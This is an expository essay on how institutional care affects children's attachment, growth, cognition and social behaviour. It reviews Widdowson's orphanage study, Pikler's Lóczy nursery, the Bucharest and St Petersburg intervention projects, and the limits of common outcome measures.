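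Attachment is the bond that an infant forms, mostly during its first year, with the particular people who look after it. A one-year-old goes to one of these people when frightened and explores more freely when they are near. A child cannot form this bond with staff who keep changing. In pooled studies, nearly three-quarters of children in institutions behaved in confused or contradictory ways towards even their favourite caregiver, a pattern that researchers call disorganised attachment. This difference from family-raised children is well documented, but Van IJzendoorn and colleagues leave open whether the classification means the same thing in an institution as in a family. A child classified this way in an institution may have no real bond with the adult in the test.

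### How growth can falter when food is available

Many children in institutions are also small for their age. This is puzzling if they get enough food, and the explanation seems to depend on how old the child is.

When infants grow poorly for no apparent medical reason, the main cause is usually that they get too little food. *Emotional Deprivation in Children* (Rogol, 2020) describes a study of 16 such infants, aged 3 to 24 months. In hospital they gained weight with either minimal or intensive mothering, as long as they got enough calories. Some of their mothers admitted withholding food.

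A ward can have plenty of food and still underfeed a particular baby. A slow feeder needs someone to wait, notice when the teat slips out and try again, which doesn't happen when a nurse leaves the bottle in the bed. This is an inference from how babies feed, since the infants in the study came from family homes. Touch may also matter. Bogin reports experiments by Tiffany Field in which premature babies in incubators grew about 50% faster with as little as 15 minutes of gloved touch. Those babies were fragile and had little other physical contact, so a healthy baby might benefit much less.

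From the age of two or three, a different mechanism becomes more important. The pituitary gland can release less growth hormone when a child is under severe emotional strain. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore studied 13 very short children, aged 3 to 11, from troubled homes. They gave eight of them insulin to lower their blood sugar, which normally triggers a release of growth hormone, and six barely responded. The children then spent several months in a convalescent hospital without hormones or special psychological treatment. They grew about 1.65 cm a month, more than three times the normal rate, and all six now passed the test. Most slowed down again after going home.

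Rogol argues that these changes came too quickly for better nutrition to explain them. The hormone levels are also evidence against hunger as the cause, because a malnourished child usually has plenty of growth hormone but has stopped responding to it, whereas these children were producing hardly any.

Other studies have been less clear. In one group of 16 children with similar histories, 15 had normal growth hormone, possibly because levels can recover within days or weeks after a child leaves home. David Skuse and colleagues found that the reversible hormone failure mostly affected children who overate and scavenged for food. Other short children from stressful homes ate little, and their stunting seemed to come from poor nutrition. A comparison group from equally stressful homes had grown normally, so stress does not always stunt growth.

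All these children lived with families. The same hormonal failure may also stunt children in institutions, but this is less certain. Researchers proposed the idea because growth deficits remained after they adjusted for nutrition and disease, and Berens and Nelson treat it as a hypothesis. *Anthropometrics of Estonian children in relation to family disruption* found that children in orphanages were about 0.4 standard deviations shorter than children living with two parents, but no thinner for their height. The orphanage children were therefore probably getting enough calories, although they may have lacked iron or other nutrients.

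The food in institutions is often poor. DeLacey et al. (2020), in *The nutritional status of children living within institutionalized care*, reviewed 25 studies and found stunting rates from 9% to 72%. Half of the studies with dietary information reported too little food or too little variety. A child's small size therefore can't be attributed to a lack of affection without first checking the child's diet.

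### Elsie Widdowson's two orphanages

The best-known evidence that adults' treatment of children can matter more than extra food came about by accident in occupied Germany. In 1948 the British nutritionist Elsie Widdowson wanted to know whether more bread would help undernourished children grow. *The importance of tender loving care* (Arens and Ashwell, 2015) reports that she recruited two small municipal orphanages, each with about 50 children aged 4 to 14, all of them short and thin.

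The researchers weighed the children every fortnight for a year. For the first six months, both homes had only the official rations. For the next six, one home also received unlimited bread, with some extra margarine or jam and concentrated orange juice.

The home with the extra food did worse. According to *Effects of early nutrition on neurological and mental competence in human beings* (1985), a journal editorial, the investigators traced this to a strict matron, Fräulein Schwartz, who had moved from the Bienenhaus orphanage to Vogelsnest just as the extra bread began there. Kinder women ran whichever home she was not in. Rogol adds that the children constantly feared she would reprimand them in public, particularly at meals. She had eight favourites, whom she treated well and took with her to Vogelsnest.

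Widdowson published the study in 1951. Rogol gives these weight gains:

| Children | First six months | Gain | Second six months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelsnest | Kind matron, official rations | 1.4 kg | Harsh matron, extra food | 0.8 kg |
| Bienenhaus | Harsh matron, official rations | 0.4 kg | Kind matron, official rations | 2.0 kg |
| The eight favourites | In the harsh matron's favour, official rations | 0.5 kg | In her favour, extra food | 3.8 kg |

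For comparison, a healthy nine-year-old today gains roughly 1.5 kg in six months.

In the first half of the year the rations were the same, and the children under the harsh matron gained 1 kg less. In the second half her home had more food, but its children still fell behind, so a difference in rations cannot explain the result. Because the extra food and the harsh matron were in the same home, the study could not properly test the effect of the bread. Only her favourites had both the extra food and a matron who was kind to them. They gained the most, which suggests that the extra food helped children who were not afraid at mealtimes. But there were only eight of them, and the matron may have picked children who were already healthier or older.

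The study is only suggestive. It involved two homes and one harsh matron, whose effect nobody had planned to measure. A change of season or an outbreak of illness in one home could have contributed to the reversal. Although bread was unlimited, fear may have put the children off their food, which could explain their slower growth without any hormonal effect.

Widdowson's study is also a poor guide to what happened to the babies in Zurich. Most of the children she studied were of school age, and she measured their weight, not their language or attachment. Their matron frightened them, whereas the Zurich babies mainly lacked company.

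### Emmi Pikler's nursery in Budapest

Freud and Burlingham (1944), in *Infants Without Families*, asked how many of the developmental failures they saw in residential nurseries were inherent, and how many the nurseries could avoid by changing their methods. Emmi Pikler, a Hungarian paediatrician, put different methods into practice at Lóczy, the home for infants without parents that she opened in 1946 on Lóczy Street in Budapest.

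Tardos (2010), in *Introducing the Piklerian developmental approach*, describes care at Lóczy as a meeting of two people. Pikler taught the nurses in detail how to touch a baby, pick it up, hold it and respond to its signals. While bathing or feeding a baby, a nurse was supposed to talk to it, watch its reactions and adjust to them. Between these times, the babies moved and played on their own initiative, and adults did not prop them up or urge them to walk.

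The nursery also limited the number of adults. Four nurses looked after a group of eight children, and each nurse had special responsibility for two of them. In *The Role of Body Caring Activities in the Piklerian Approach of Mothering* (2010), Vamos describes continuous work to harmonise the four nurses' movements so that a baby could make sense of them. According to Gaté (2020), by five or six months babies behaved differently towards their own nurse than towards the other three. The institute wanted this attachment but kept it within limits, partly to stop nurses from having favourites. A baby at Lóczy therefore had a familiar caregiver for part of the day and similar handling from the others for the rest.

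In *The Pikler Institute and the Pikler-Loczy Method* (2010), the American child psychiatrist Charles Zeanah was puzzled that an adult's investment in a child should be clearest during physical care rather than, say, play. There may be no good reason for this in a family, but in an institution physical care may be the only time when a baby has an adult to itself. Pikler had nurses give each child individual attention during work they had to do anyway.

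The evidence on how the children turned out is thin. *Reflections on "Loczy"*, an admirer's account, says that more than 1,700 children grew up there and thrived. Tardos, the institute's director, writes that follow-up studies prove the children became healthy, active, self-confident and trusting of adults. Her reading list includes data on former residents' social adjustment that Pikler and Judit Falk published in 1972. Those data were the institute's assessment of its own work, and supporting the claim of success requires a comparison with similar children raised elsewhere.

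Zeanah, who had never visited Lóczy, wanted to know what attachments the babies formed and how they compared with other children, and called for a formal evaluation. He added that foster care had done better than institutional care on virtually every measure in every study that compared them, so foster parents might be better placed to use Pikler's methods. Lóczy shows that nurses can give a baby individual attention during routine tasks, but it is still uncertain how far this protected the children.

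### What a record of tasks leaves out

A chart of feeds and baths at Lóczy would have looked much like one from any other well-run home, even if it had included the volume of milk and the length of each feed. To tell the homes apart, an observer would need to note whether the nurse paused when the baby turned away, whether she answered its sounds, and whether she was the same nurse as the day before.

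This matters when an institution changes how it does a task. Suppose a home like those in Zurich bought a device to hold the babies' bottles. The nurses would have more time for other work, and the charts would show no loss, even if feeding had been most of a baby's human contact.

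## Experiments that changed the care and measured the result

Pikler changed how nurses treated babies, but she had no comparison group, so we don't know how much the babies gained. Two projects with comparison groups began around 2000. In Bucharest, researchers randomly chose which children would move from institutions to foster families. In St Petersburg, researchers kept the children in their institutions and changed how the staff worked. The Bucharest project was the better experiment, but the St Petersburg project came closer to isolating the effect of relational care.

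### The Bucharest trial

Zeanah (2003) lists the questions behind the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, including how far children can recover from early deprivation, whether recovery has an age limit, and which elements of care produce it. Earlier researchers could address these questions only indirectly.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023), which pools nearly 20 years of results, describes the design. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 who had medical conditions that severely affect development, such as genetic syndromes. That left 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, all abandoned at or soon after birth. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat, keeping siblings together, and assigned 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.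 They also followed local children who had never lived in an institution.

Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers set up their own network. They advertised, screened the applicants and chose 56 families for the 68 children. Social workers, regularly advised by American clinicians, supported the families and encouraged them to commit emotionally to their foster children. The children were nearly two years old on average when they moved, so even the foster group had spent most of its infancy in an institution.

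The main analyses keep every child in the group assigned by the draw, wherever the child later lived. This rule, called intention-to-treat, keeps the comparison fair, because children who change placements may differ from those who stay. It also tends to understate the benefit of family care. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to families, and 37 of the 65 children in the foster group had left their original foster family.

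### The ethics of drawing lots

Drawing lots to decide which children stay in an institution sounds harsh, particularly when the researchers had good reason to think that families were better. The ethical case for it is that there would have been hardly any foster places without the project, so the draw gave 68 children a family and took nothing away from the others. A lottery is also fairer than letting adults pick the most appealing babies.

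The project had several safeguards. After the draw, the Romanian child protection authorities made every decision about where a child should live, and no child stayed in an institution solely because of the study. Each child's legal guardian consented, and local child protection commissions and the ethics boards of the investigators' universities approved the research. The trial ended when the children were 54 months old, and the Romanian government then took over support of the foster families.

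The results also mattered to many more children than the 136 in the trial. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) write in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* that Romania urgently had to decide how to care for tens of thousands of children in institutions. Studies without random assignment could not settle which care was best, because a sceptic could blame the children's delays on their backgrounds.

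This argument is persuasive, but it depends on foster homes being scarce. The investigators funded the foster network themselves, so a critic can reply that the money they spent on testing children might have paid for more foster homes. That would have helped some of the other 68 children at once, but it would have left the government with weaker evidence for its decisions about all the rest.

### Results from early childhood to adulthood

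*Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007) reports that, at 42 and 54 months, children who had stayed in institutions scored markedly lower on cognitive tests than both those in foster care and those who had never been in an institution. According to Humphreys and colleagues, the foster group's average advantage in the earlier rounds of testing was between 5.3 and 8.6 points.

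Growth recovered faster than test scores. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that after 12 months all the foster children were in the normal range for height and 90% were for weight, but their head size had not caught up in the same way. Children whose foster parents were more responsive and affectionate caught up more.

At 18, the foster group had an average IQ of 73.5 and the usual-care group 64.7. Humphreys and colleagues estimated the difference at 9 points, using a model that allows for participants who scored too low to complete the test. This is an effect size of 0.6 using the conventional standard deviation of 15, or 0.45 using this sample's larger one. Only 95 of the 136 participants took part at that age. The standard error was 4 points, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Similar results at earlier ages make it unlikely that the advantage is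 due to chance.

Early programmes for disadvantaged children often raise test scores only temporarily, so an advantage that lasts 16 years is unusual. The advantage was also a side effect, since the researchers had designed the foster care to improve relationships rather than intelligence.

The foster group still scored about 21 points below the never-institutionalised group, which averaged 94.8. The study did not randomly assign children to that second group, so some of the gap may come from differences in prenatal care or family background. We therefore cannot treat the gap as the permanent effect of two years in an institution.

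The 2023 synthesis combines 7,088 scores from 130 children, collected when they were between 30 months and 18 years old. In the table below, a positive effect size means the foster group did better.

| Outcome | Effect size | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reactive attachment disorder (seldom seeking comfort when upset) | 0.61 | Yes |
| IQ | 0.39 | Yes |
| Signs of disinhibited social engagement disorder (going off with strangers) | 0.35 | Yes |
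| Height, weight and head circumference | 0.28 | Yes |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | 0.22 | Yes |
| Aggression, rule-breaking and similar problems | 0.15 | No |
| Brain electrical activity (relative alpha power) | 0.06 | No |
| Symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.05 | No |

Caregivers supplied most of the information about symptoms, and foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institution staff would. This could somewhat exaggerate the measured effect on attachment, but not the effects on IQ or height.

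*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Megan Hare and colleagues that also found a benefit in adaptive functioning, or practical skills such as looking after oneself and getting on with people. At nearly 19, participants from the foster group functioned on average like people aged 15.2, and those from the usual-care group like people aged 12.5. The foster group was ahead mainly in communication and social skills, and both groups were well behind the never-institutionalised one.

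### What foster care did not improve

ADHD symptoms were about equally common in both groups throughout childhood. For aggression and rule-breaking, the synthesis found almost no difference at younger ages but a medium-sized one in adolescence, so a study that stopped at age eight would have missed it. The brain measure is harder to interpret because the overall effect was close to zero, yet children who entered foster care earlier scored higher than those who entered later. The synthesis used only one of several possible measures of brain activity, and another might have given a different result.

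On the IQ test at 18, the differences in working memory and perceptual reasoning were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Working memory may still have been affected, since its estimated difference of 7.9 points was slightly larger than the statistically significant difference of 7.8 points in processing speed.

The foster group did worse in one respect. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026) examined 139 participants at an average age of 22.6, including some who had always lived with their families. Those who had been in institutions had poorer lipid metabolism (how the body handles fats such as cholesterol). But the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group. It also included most of the participants whose body mass index had risen fastest since infancy. Metabolic syndrome, a cluster of warning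 signs for heart disease and diabetes, was most common among these fast gainers. Toddlers' rapid weight gain looked like a success at 12 months but was a less reliable surrogate outcome for adult health.

### Why the foster children did better

Humphreys and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out which of the many differences between foster families and institutions mattered. They tested whether random assignment to foster care had changed an intermediate factor, whether that factor predicted IQ at 18, and how much of the foster group's advantage remained after the model accounted for that factor.

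Caregiving quality observed in early childhood accounted for 49% of the advantage, and attachment security at 42 months accounted for 71%. These figures overlap and cannot be added, because good care works partly by making the child's attachment more secure. Height, weight, head circumference, motor development and the cortisol response to stress did not explain the advantage.

This supports the idea that relational care produced the benefit, but it is weaker evidence than the trial itself. The researchers randomised the placement but not the quality of care within it, and a bright, lively toddler may prompt an adult to be more responsive. Humphreys and colleagues also could not rule out better food, schools or neighbourhoods as causes.

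Hare's team found that caregiving quality explained part of the difference in adaptive functioning too. Staff who knew the families rated the care when the participants were 12 and 16. By then, a capable teenager could easily have influenced the care as well as benefited from it.

### The St Petersburg orphanages

The St Petersburg-USA project tested the effect of caregiving more directly, because the children stayed in the same institutions with the same food and medical care. It took place in three Baby Homes, Russian state institutions for children up to the age of four. *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development* (Groark, McCall and colleagues, 2003) describes the homes as adequate by American standards in medicine, nutrition, hygiene, toys and staff numbers, though the toys tended to sit on shelves, sometimes neatly labelled.

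Caregivers worked quickly and mostly in silence. During three hours of observation, they talked to the children for less than 13 minutes and spent one or two minutes responding to anything an infant did. Crying went unanswered for 10 to 12 minutes. Caregivers moved children to a new group at about 3, 9, 12 and 24 months, and many staff worked shifts of 24 hours or more. A child might therefore meet 60 to 100 caregivers in two years and would rarely see the same one two days in a row.

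Some of this distance was deliberate. Caregivers believed that a child who grew attached to them would cope less well in the harsher orphanages that came next, and they wanted to spare themselves the pain of separation.

The researchers gave each home a different treatment:

- One home received training and structural changes. Staff learned to respond warmly to children and follow their lead. The home also split its groups of 12 to 14 into groups of about six, and gave each small group two primary caregivers with staggered shifts, so that at least one of them was there every day. Children stopped moving between groups. For an hour each morning and afternoon, caregivers and children played together without visitors.
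- A second home received the same training but kept its old groups and shifts.
- The third home carried on as before.

The first home did far better. *Improving Institutions* (Groark and McCall, 2011) reports that the average DQ there rose from 57 to 92, and from 23 to 42 among children with disabilities. Children there also gained more height and weight than children in a home that had not changed.

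The growth result is the best evidence so far that an institution can help children grow faster by changing how adults treat them. The menu stayed the same, but the children may have eaten more, since caregivers with smaller groups had more time for slow eaters. *Case report*, an account of similar changes in Kazakhstan, also describes faster growth, but only a few infants experienced the full changes and the project had few controls.

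A rise of 35 DQ points is extraordinary, but its size calls for caution. Groark and McCall themselves note that almost any extra stimulation can add 10 to 20 points when children are this far behind. The test's norms came from about 50 American children per half-year age band in 1988, so a score of 92 does not show that the children were nearly normal for their own population.

The design is also weaker than Bucharest's. The project did not randomly assign children to homes, and it tested each treatment in only one home, so a better director or calmer staff could have produced part of the difference. Two of the project's researchers worked at the home that received both changes, and their enthusiasm may have improved its results. Still, the staff maintained the changes for at least five years after the project ended, on the home's regular state budget, and reported feeling less overworked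 and anxious.

### What training alone achieved

According to Groark and McCall, children in the training-only home improved, but not substantially more than those in the unchanged home. Hawk, McCall and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience*, reached a more favourable conclusion by following individual children instead of comparing group averages. They analysed 285 children without serious disabilities. The next table covers those who entered within three months of birth and had never lived in a family. It shows how many more points a month a child gained than a similar child in the unchanged home.

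| Skill | Training only | Training and stable small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and social | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Communication | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Cognitive | 3.2 | 1.9 |

In the unchanged home, children's personal-social and communication scores fell by more than two points a month. Training alone stopped that fall. Adding stable caregivers made the personal-social scores rise, and these were the only scores on which the two treated homes clearly differed. Hawk and colleagues conclude that sensitive care matters more for thinking, while a consistent caregiver matters more for social development.

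That conclusion may be too simple, because low starting scores could have inflated the gains in both treated homes. Children in both had started about 15 points below those in the unchanged home on personal-social skills, and those in the training-only home had also started lower on cognitive skills. Children who score unusually low on one test tend to score higher on the next even if their care doesn't change. This makes the apparent cognitive benefit of training alone particularly doubtful.

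Caregivers had 25 days of classes, and supervisors then watched them on the ward and gave feedback. In both homes they scored much higher on a written test afterwards, so an inspector who checked only the test would have judged the training equally successful in each. But observers on the wards saw caregivers' behaviour improve strongly in the first year in the home that had also changed its groups and shifts, and only modestly in the training-only home. The training-only home did not overtake the unchanged home until the second year, when care in the unchanged home got worse. Most of the caregivers were mothers who already knew how to talk to a baby, but they had little chance to do it with a dozen children to look after and a different group the next day.

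The differences between children from these homes shrank once they left. Julian (2015), in *The Development of Children Adopted Following a Social-Emotional Intervention in an Institution*, followed children for up to eight years after adoption. Those from the treated homes tended to be more securely attached, and those from the home with both changes were also less likely to be indiscriminately friendly to strangers. But children from all three homes were on average within the normal range, and a few results were unfavorable, such as poorer self-control and planning among children who had spent longer in the treated homes. *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families* also found fewer lasting differences than expected. Both studies relied on parents' ratings, which may miss small differences. The results may also mean that a good family can make up for much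 of what a poor institution lacked, at least for children who leave early.

### Selection into institutions

The oldest objection to blaming institutions is that the children were different before they arrived. McCall, Groark and colleagues (2012) accept much of this in *The Development and Care of Institutionally Reared Children*. Some groups of children in institutions have unusually high rates of low birth weight, prenatal exposure to alcohol or drugs, and early neglect or abuse at home, any of which could delay development.

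McCall and colleagues reply that children improve quickly in every area after they join a family, and that those who spent longer in an institution have more problems. Neither point is conclusive by itself, because families may choose the healthier children and leave behind those who were already struggling.

The pattern across countries is harder to explain by selection. In the English and Romanian Adoptees study, long-term problems were much more common among children who had left Romania's worst institutions after about six months of age. Among children adopted from Russian institutions, where the deprivation was mainly psychosocial, the rise came for those who left after about 18 months. In a mixed group that included many children from China, who had probably had better care, it came at around two years. The children's backgrounds alone would not obviously explain why the age threshold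 was lower where care was worse. But these studies did not all measure the same problems, so the comparison is rough.

The Bucharest draw answers the objection. Before it, the two groups were similar in cognitive ability, physical growth and the share of their lives spent in institutions. Their prenatal risks should also have been similar, apart from chance differences. Selection can still explain part of the gap between either group and the never-institutionalised children, but it cannot easily explain why the foster group did better than the children not assigned to foster care.

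### Unusually good foster care

Another objection is that the Bucharest trial compared ordinary institutions with exceptional foster care. Its foster parents were carefully chosen, well supported and encouraged to treat the child as their own. Humphreys says, in an article by Somers about the results at age 18, that American foster care often moves children between homes, which makes it harder for them to form attachments. Groark and McCall say that foster care by people who are paid but not selected, trained or supported may not be much better than a good institution, and that children who go back to troubled parents often develop no better than those who stay in institutions.

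This objection is a good reason not to expect the Bucharest results from whatever replaces a closed institution. It does much less to weaken the claim that relational care matters, because the project tried to provide exactly that kind of care, from a responsive, committed adult. The children's later outcomes also support the claim. In adolescence, those who were still with their original foster family had better cognitive and physical outcomes and fewer psychological symptoms than those who had moved. The two groups had looked similar before the trial, but difficult behaviour may have caused some of the moves, so stability probably does not explain the whole difference.

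### Institutions that did no worse than families

The most serious contrary evidence comes from poorer countries. Whetten, Ostermann and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of the Wellbeing of Orphans and Abandoned Children Ages 6–12*, studied 1,357 children in 83 institutions and 1,480 orphaned or abandoned children living in the surrounding communities. The children came from six areas of Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Tanzania. Those in institutions were no worse off than those in the community in health, growth, emotional wellbeing or cognitive ability, and they generally did better than community children whose main caregiver was not a biological parent.

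After adjustment for area, age and sex, whether a child lived in an institution or in the community explained at most 7% of the variation in any outcome. Most of the variation was between children in the same setting. The sample was more representative than in most earlier research, which had covered only one or a few institutions. The researchers listed every eligible institution in each area and sampled them at random.

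A strong reply from supporters of family care is that most of these children had spent their infancy elsewhere. Only 5% had entered their institution before age two, and about three-quarters had entered at five or later. A quarter had been there for less than a year. Whetten and colleagues state that the results do not apply to younger children. They also did not record why children had entered an institution or whether they had lived in another one before, so selection could have biased the results in either direction.

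The alternatives to institutions also differed, since a poor household struggling to feed its own children can offer a grieving child less than a supported foster family could offer a toddler in Bucharest. Dozier, Zeanah and colleagues (2012), in *Institutional Care for Young Children*, mention Whetten and colleagues' findings but cite a randomised trial, among other studies, as evidence that institutions harm young children. The two sets of findings are compatible, since an institution may harm a baby and still be a tolerable home for an eight-year-old who has no better option.

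*Factors affecting the psychosocial well-being of orphan and separated children*, a later analysis of 2,013 children from the same project, helps explain the result. It found that four aspects of the quality of care all predicted how well children were doing. When the quality of care was similar, children in institutions and families did almost equally well. Living in a family is a proxy for good care, but apparently a poor one in these places. The analysis shows associations rather than causes, and the children were again well past infancy.

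Institutions for younger children also vary. A review of long-term studies from Romania, Greece and Hong Kong/China found strikingly different results. One possibility discussed in the review is that lasting harm depends on deprivation as severe as Romania's, where children lacked almost everything. Severity probably matters, as the adoption studies suggest, but the three countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of the deprivation caused the harm.

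The St Petersburg study is more informative on this point. The children there had adequate food, medicine and toys, but in the home that did not change its care, the youngest arrivals still fell further behind in social and communication skills every month.

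## Which measures showed the harm and which missed it

People's view of an institution has often depended on what they measured. The St Petersburg researchers saw the decline in the unchanged home because they kept testing the children's skills. An inspector who checked only food, medicine and toys would have missed it.

| Instrument | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of deaths and illnesses | Whether children survive and stay well | Any harm to a physically healthy child |
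| Staffing ratio, timetable or staff test | What the institution provides on paper | Whether the child receives it |
| Timed observation of the ward | How often adults talk and respond to a child | The effect on the child |
| Tape measure and scales | Height, weight and head size | The cause of poor growth |
| Developmental or intelligence test | What a child can do with an examiner's full attention | How the child treats other people |
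| General behaviour questionnaire | Common problems that a caregiver or teacher has noticed | Unusual behaviour, and problems that bother nobody |
| Strange Situation | How a toddler reacts when a caregiver leaves and returns | Skills, and behaviour in everyday surroundings |
| Test with an unfamiliar adult | Whether a child goes off with a stranger | Children who withdraw from everyone |

### Inputs and outcomes

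Staffing ratios and timetables describe what an institution provides, which can be much more than a particular child receives. In their 2020 *Lancet* review, van IJzendoorn and colleagues describe an institution with one caregiver for every six children during the day. If caregivers divided their attention equally, each child would have it about 17% of the time. Video recordings showed that children spent an average of 6% of their waking time interacting with caregivers, or about 40 minutes in an 11-hour day.

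Observing the ward is therefore a better check on inputs than reading the staff list. Researchers rated Metera on a scale for group childcare that covers conversation and play as well as personal care. According to van IJzendoorn and colleagues, it scored extremely low in every area compared with ordinary childcare centres. The caregivers were also less sensitive than mothers at home, even when they had only one infant to care for, so hiring more caregivers might not have been enough.

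Finding out how care affects a child requires measuring the child's outcomes, because even careful observation of the care cannot show its effects. Outcome measures differ greatly in how much harm they detect.

### The pooled results of 308 studies

The 2020 review by van IJzendoorn and colleagues is the largest comparison of outcomes. It combined 308 studies of children who were living in institutions or had left them. Of these, 202 dealt with the effects of living in an institution and included 34,823 institutional children from 68 countries. The reviewers left out the Bucharest trial so they could compare its results with those of the other studies.

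Eighty percent of the studies compared institutional children with published norms or with children living with their biological parents. The reviewers used each study's raw averages because few studies had adjusted for the same background factors. The results therefore measure the whole gap between the groups, including any part that existed before the children entered institutions. A larger effect size below means the institutional children did worse.

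| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (*g*) | What an inspector relying on it would have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circumference | 20 | 1.44 | Something is badly wrong, perhaps hunger or illness |
| Growth (height and weight) | 55 | 1.18 | The children are much too small, so improve the food |
| Cognition | 116 | 0.81 | The children are far behind, so add toys and teaching |
| Attention | 28 | 0.50 | Many of the children are restless |
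| Socioemotional development | 146 | 0.32 | The children are slightly more troubled than others |
| Physical health | 46 | 0.29 | Medical care is nearly good enough |

Physical checks did show the harm, and the largest gaps of all were in tape measurements, but the results are hard to interpret. An inspector who found undersized children would probably look at their diet, and in many institutions that would be correct. But in a home with good food, the inspector might find nothing to fix. Weight alone could also be reassuring if the children were short but not thin, as in the Estonian orphanages.

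Physical health shows a small gap partly because many researchers examined the children months or years after they had left institutions. Studies that examined them within a year of leaving found an effect of 0.63. Some studies also counted dental health, which was sometimes better in institutions.

The results varied widely between studies. I², the share of this variation that reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, was between 90% and 97% for all six outcomes. As a rough estimate from the published intervals, about two-thirds of studies would have a true effect between 0.4 and 1.9 for growth, and between about −0.1 (slightly better than children in families) and 0.8 for socioemotional development.

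An average is therefore a poor guide to any one institution. The variation probably comes partly from the quality of the care and partly from differences in the children's ages, the tests and the comparison groups. Small studies found larger gaps in growth and cognition, so the averages for those two measures may be somewhat too high, although the reviewers' checks for unpublished results found no substantial bias.

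### Why questionnaires found so little

Researchers had studied socioemotional development more than any other outcome, in 146 studies with over 63,000 participants, yet they found one of the smallest gaps there. Most of the studies used standard questionnaires for parents or caregivers, which cover problems common among children in families. These questionnaires were unsuitable for measuring harm from institutional care, and more data could not make up for that.

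Penny Roy's thesis, *Does the type of care matter*, describes a British questionnaire that measures "unsociability" with three items: the child often fights with other children, is unpopular with them, or tends to do things alone. A child who climbs onto a stranger's lap would not score on any of them.

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues say that few studies covered the behaviour most typical of severe deprivation, such as treating strangers like familiar people. They also suggest that children in harsh or neglectful institutions may have learned not to show emotion. A caregiver then has less to report, and may well consider a silent child easy, as Schlossmann did.

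The Bucharest results are some evidence against the idea that institutions do less harm to children's emotions than to their growth. At 42 months, the socioemotional gap between children in institutions and children who had never lived in one was 0.79, more than twice the pooled figure. But the estimate is imprecise, and care in Bucharest may have been worse than average.

The same weakness affects measures of recovery. After children left institutions, their growth caught up by about one standard deviation, while their socioemotional scores improved by only 0.07 standard deviations. This small improvement is hard to interpret. The emotional problems may have persisted, or they may have eased with little change in the scores because the questionnaires barely detected them in the first place.

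### Watching a toddler with a caregiver

Direct observation of attachment gives a very different result. In the Strange Situation, a toddler and a caregiver spend about twenty minutes in an unfamiliar room with toys. A stranger comes in, and the caregiver leaves and returns twice. Observers then classify the child, mainly by what it does when the caregiver returns. A secure child usually goes to the caregiver, calms down and goes back to playing, but a disorganised child may freeze, or approach while looking away.

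Van IJzendoorn and colleagues combined 11 studies of 471 children in institutions. Only 24% of the children were securely attached, compared with a norm of 62% for children in families. Another 57% were disorganised or impossible to classify, compared with a norm of 15%. That difference corresponds to an effect size of 1.18, nearly four times the effect size for socioemotional development as a whole.

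The norms come from a 1999 analysis. A newer one, *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), reports worldwide figures of 51.6% secure and 23.5% disorganised. With those figures, the gap in disorganised attachment shrinks from 42 percentage points to about 34, which is still large. But the newer analysis also covers higher-risk groups, such as maltreated children, so its averages are probably a less suitable norm for ordinary families.

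It is less certain that disorganised attachment is more common in institutions than in abusive homes. In 2011 van IJzendoorn and colleagues estimated the rate at 51% among children maltreated by their families and nearly three-quarters among children in institutions. But the institutional figure came from only six studies, and the larger review's figure of 57% is much closer to the rate for maltreated children.

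*Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that the Bucharest researchers separately rated how far an attachment had formed, because a child in an institution may have no real bond to classify. They also interviewed caregivers about signs of attachment disorder and observed the care children received, so they did not depend on one brief test.

### Barbara Tizard's nurseries

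In the 1960s and 1970s, the British psychologist Barbara Tizard studied residential nurseries that had corrected many of the older institutions' faults. The TCJ's *‘Adoption: A Second Chance’ by Barbara Tizard*, a summary of her 1977 book, describes generous staffing, good buildings and an effort to stimulate the children by reading to them every day and taking them on outings. But the student nurses who did much of the work often moved between groups, and the nurseries discouraged close personal relationships. These nurseries come close to Gunnar's level 3, where children lack only a stable caregiver.

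Tizard followed 61 children who had entered a nursery before they were four months old and stayed beyond the age of two. At two, they were only slightly behind in intellectual development. They were also shyer and clingier than London children living at home. Thirty later went to adoptive families, 23 returned to their own families and eight went to long-term foster homes.

By four and a half, the children adopted early had an average IQ of 115, and those who had returned to their families averaged 100. These children had already left the nurseries, so their scores partly reflect their new homes, and the adoptive homes were mostly middle class. Roy describes intelligence in the nurseries as normal, while van IJzendoorn and colleagues place it in the low-to-average range and below that of children who had never lived in an institution. On either account, an inspector looking at test scores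 would have had little reason for concern.

The children's relationships with adults were less ordinary. According to the TCJ, all the children who had left by four and a half were friendly to every adult they met, including strangers. Roy's thesis, however, describes only a minority as over-friendly or indiscriminately affectionate. The behaviour appeared in both the adopted children and those who had returned to their families. The two groups' homes were very different, so the nursery years are a plausible common cause.

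When the children were eight, their teachers reported more problems with them than with other pupils, and half of the children sought more attention from teachers and strangers. But adoptive parents said their children were no more difficult than others from middle-class homes, and the psychologists who tested the adopted children noticed nothing unusual. Tizard's explanation was that a child who constantly needs attention causes trouble in a classroom. During an individual test, the child has an adult's full attention, so the problem may not appear.

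Later summaries sometimes make the outcome sound worse than Tizard did. Nelson and colleagues write that most of the children still had seriously disturbed attachments. Tizard reported that about 80% of adoptive parents felt that they and the child were attached to each other, though the proportion was lower among families that had taken a child back. Some of the adopted children who had formed a bond were still unusually friendly to strangers.

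### Several measures of the same children

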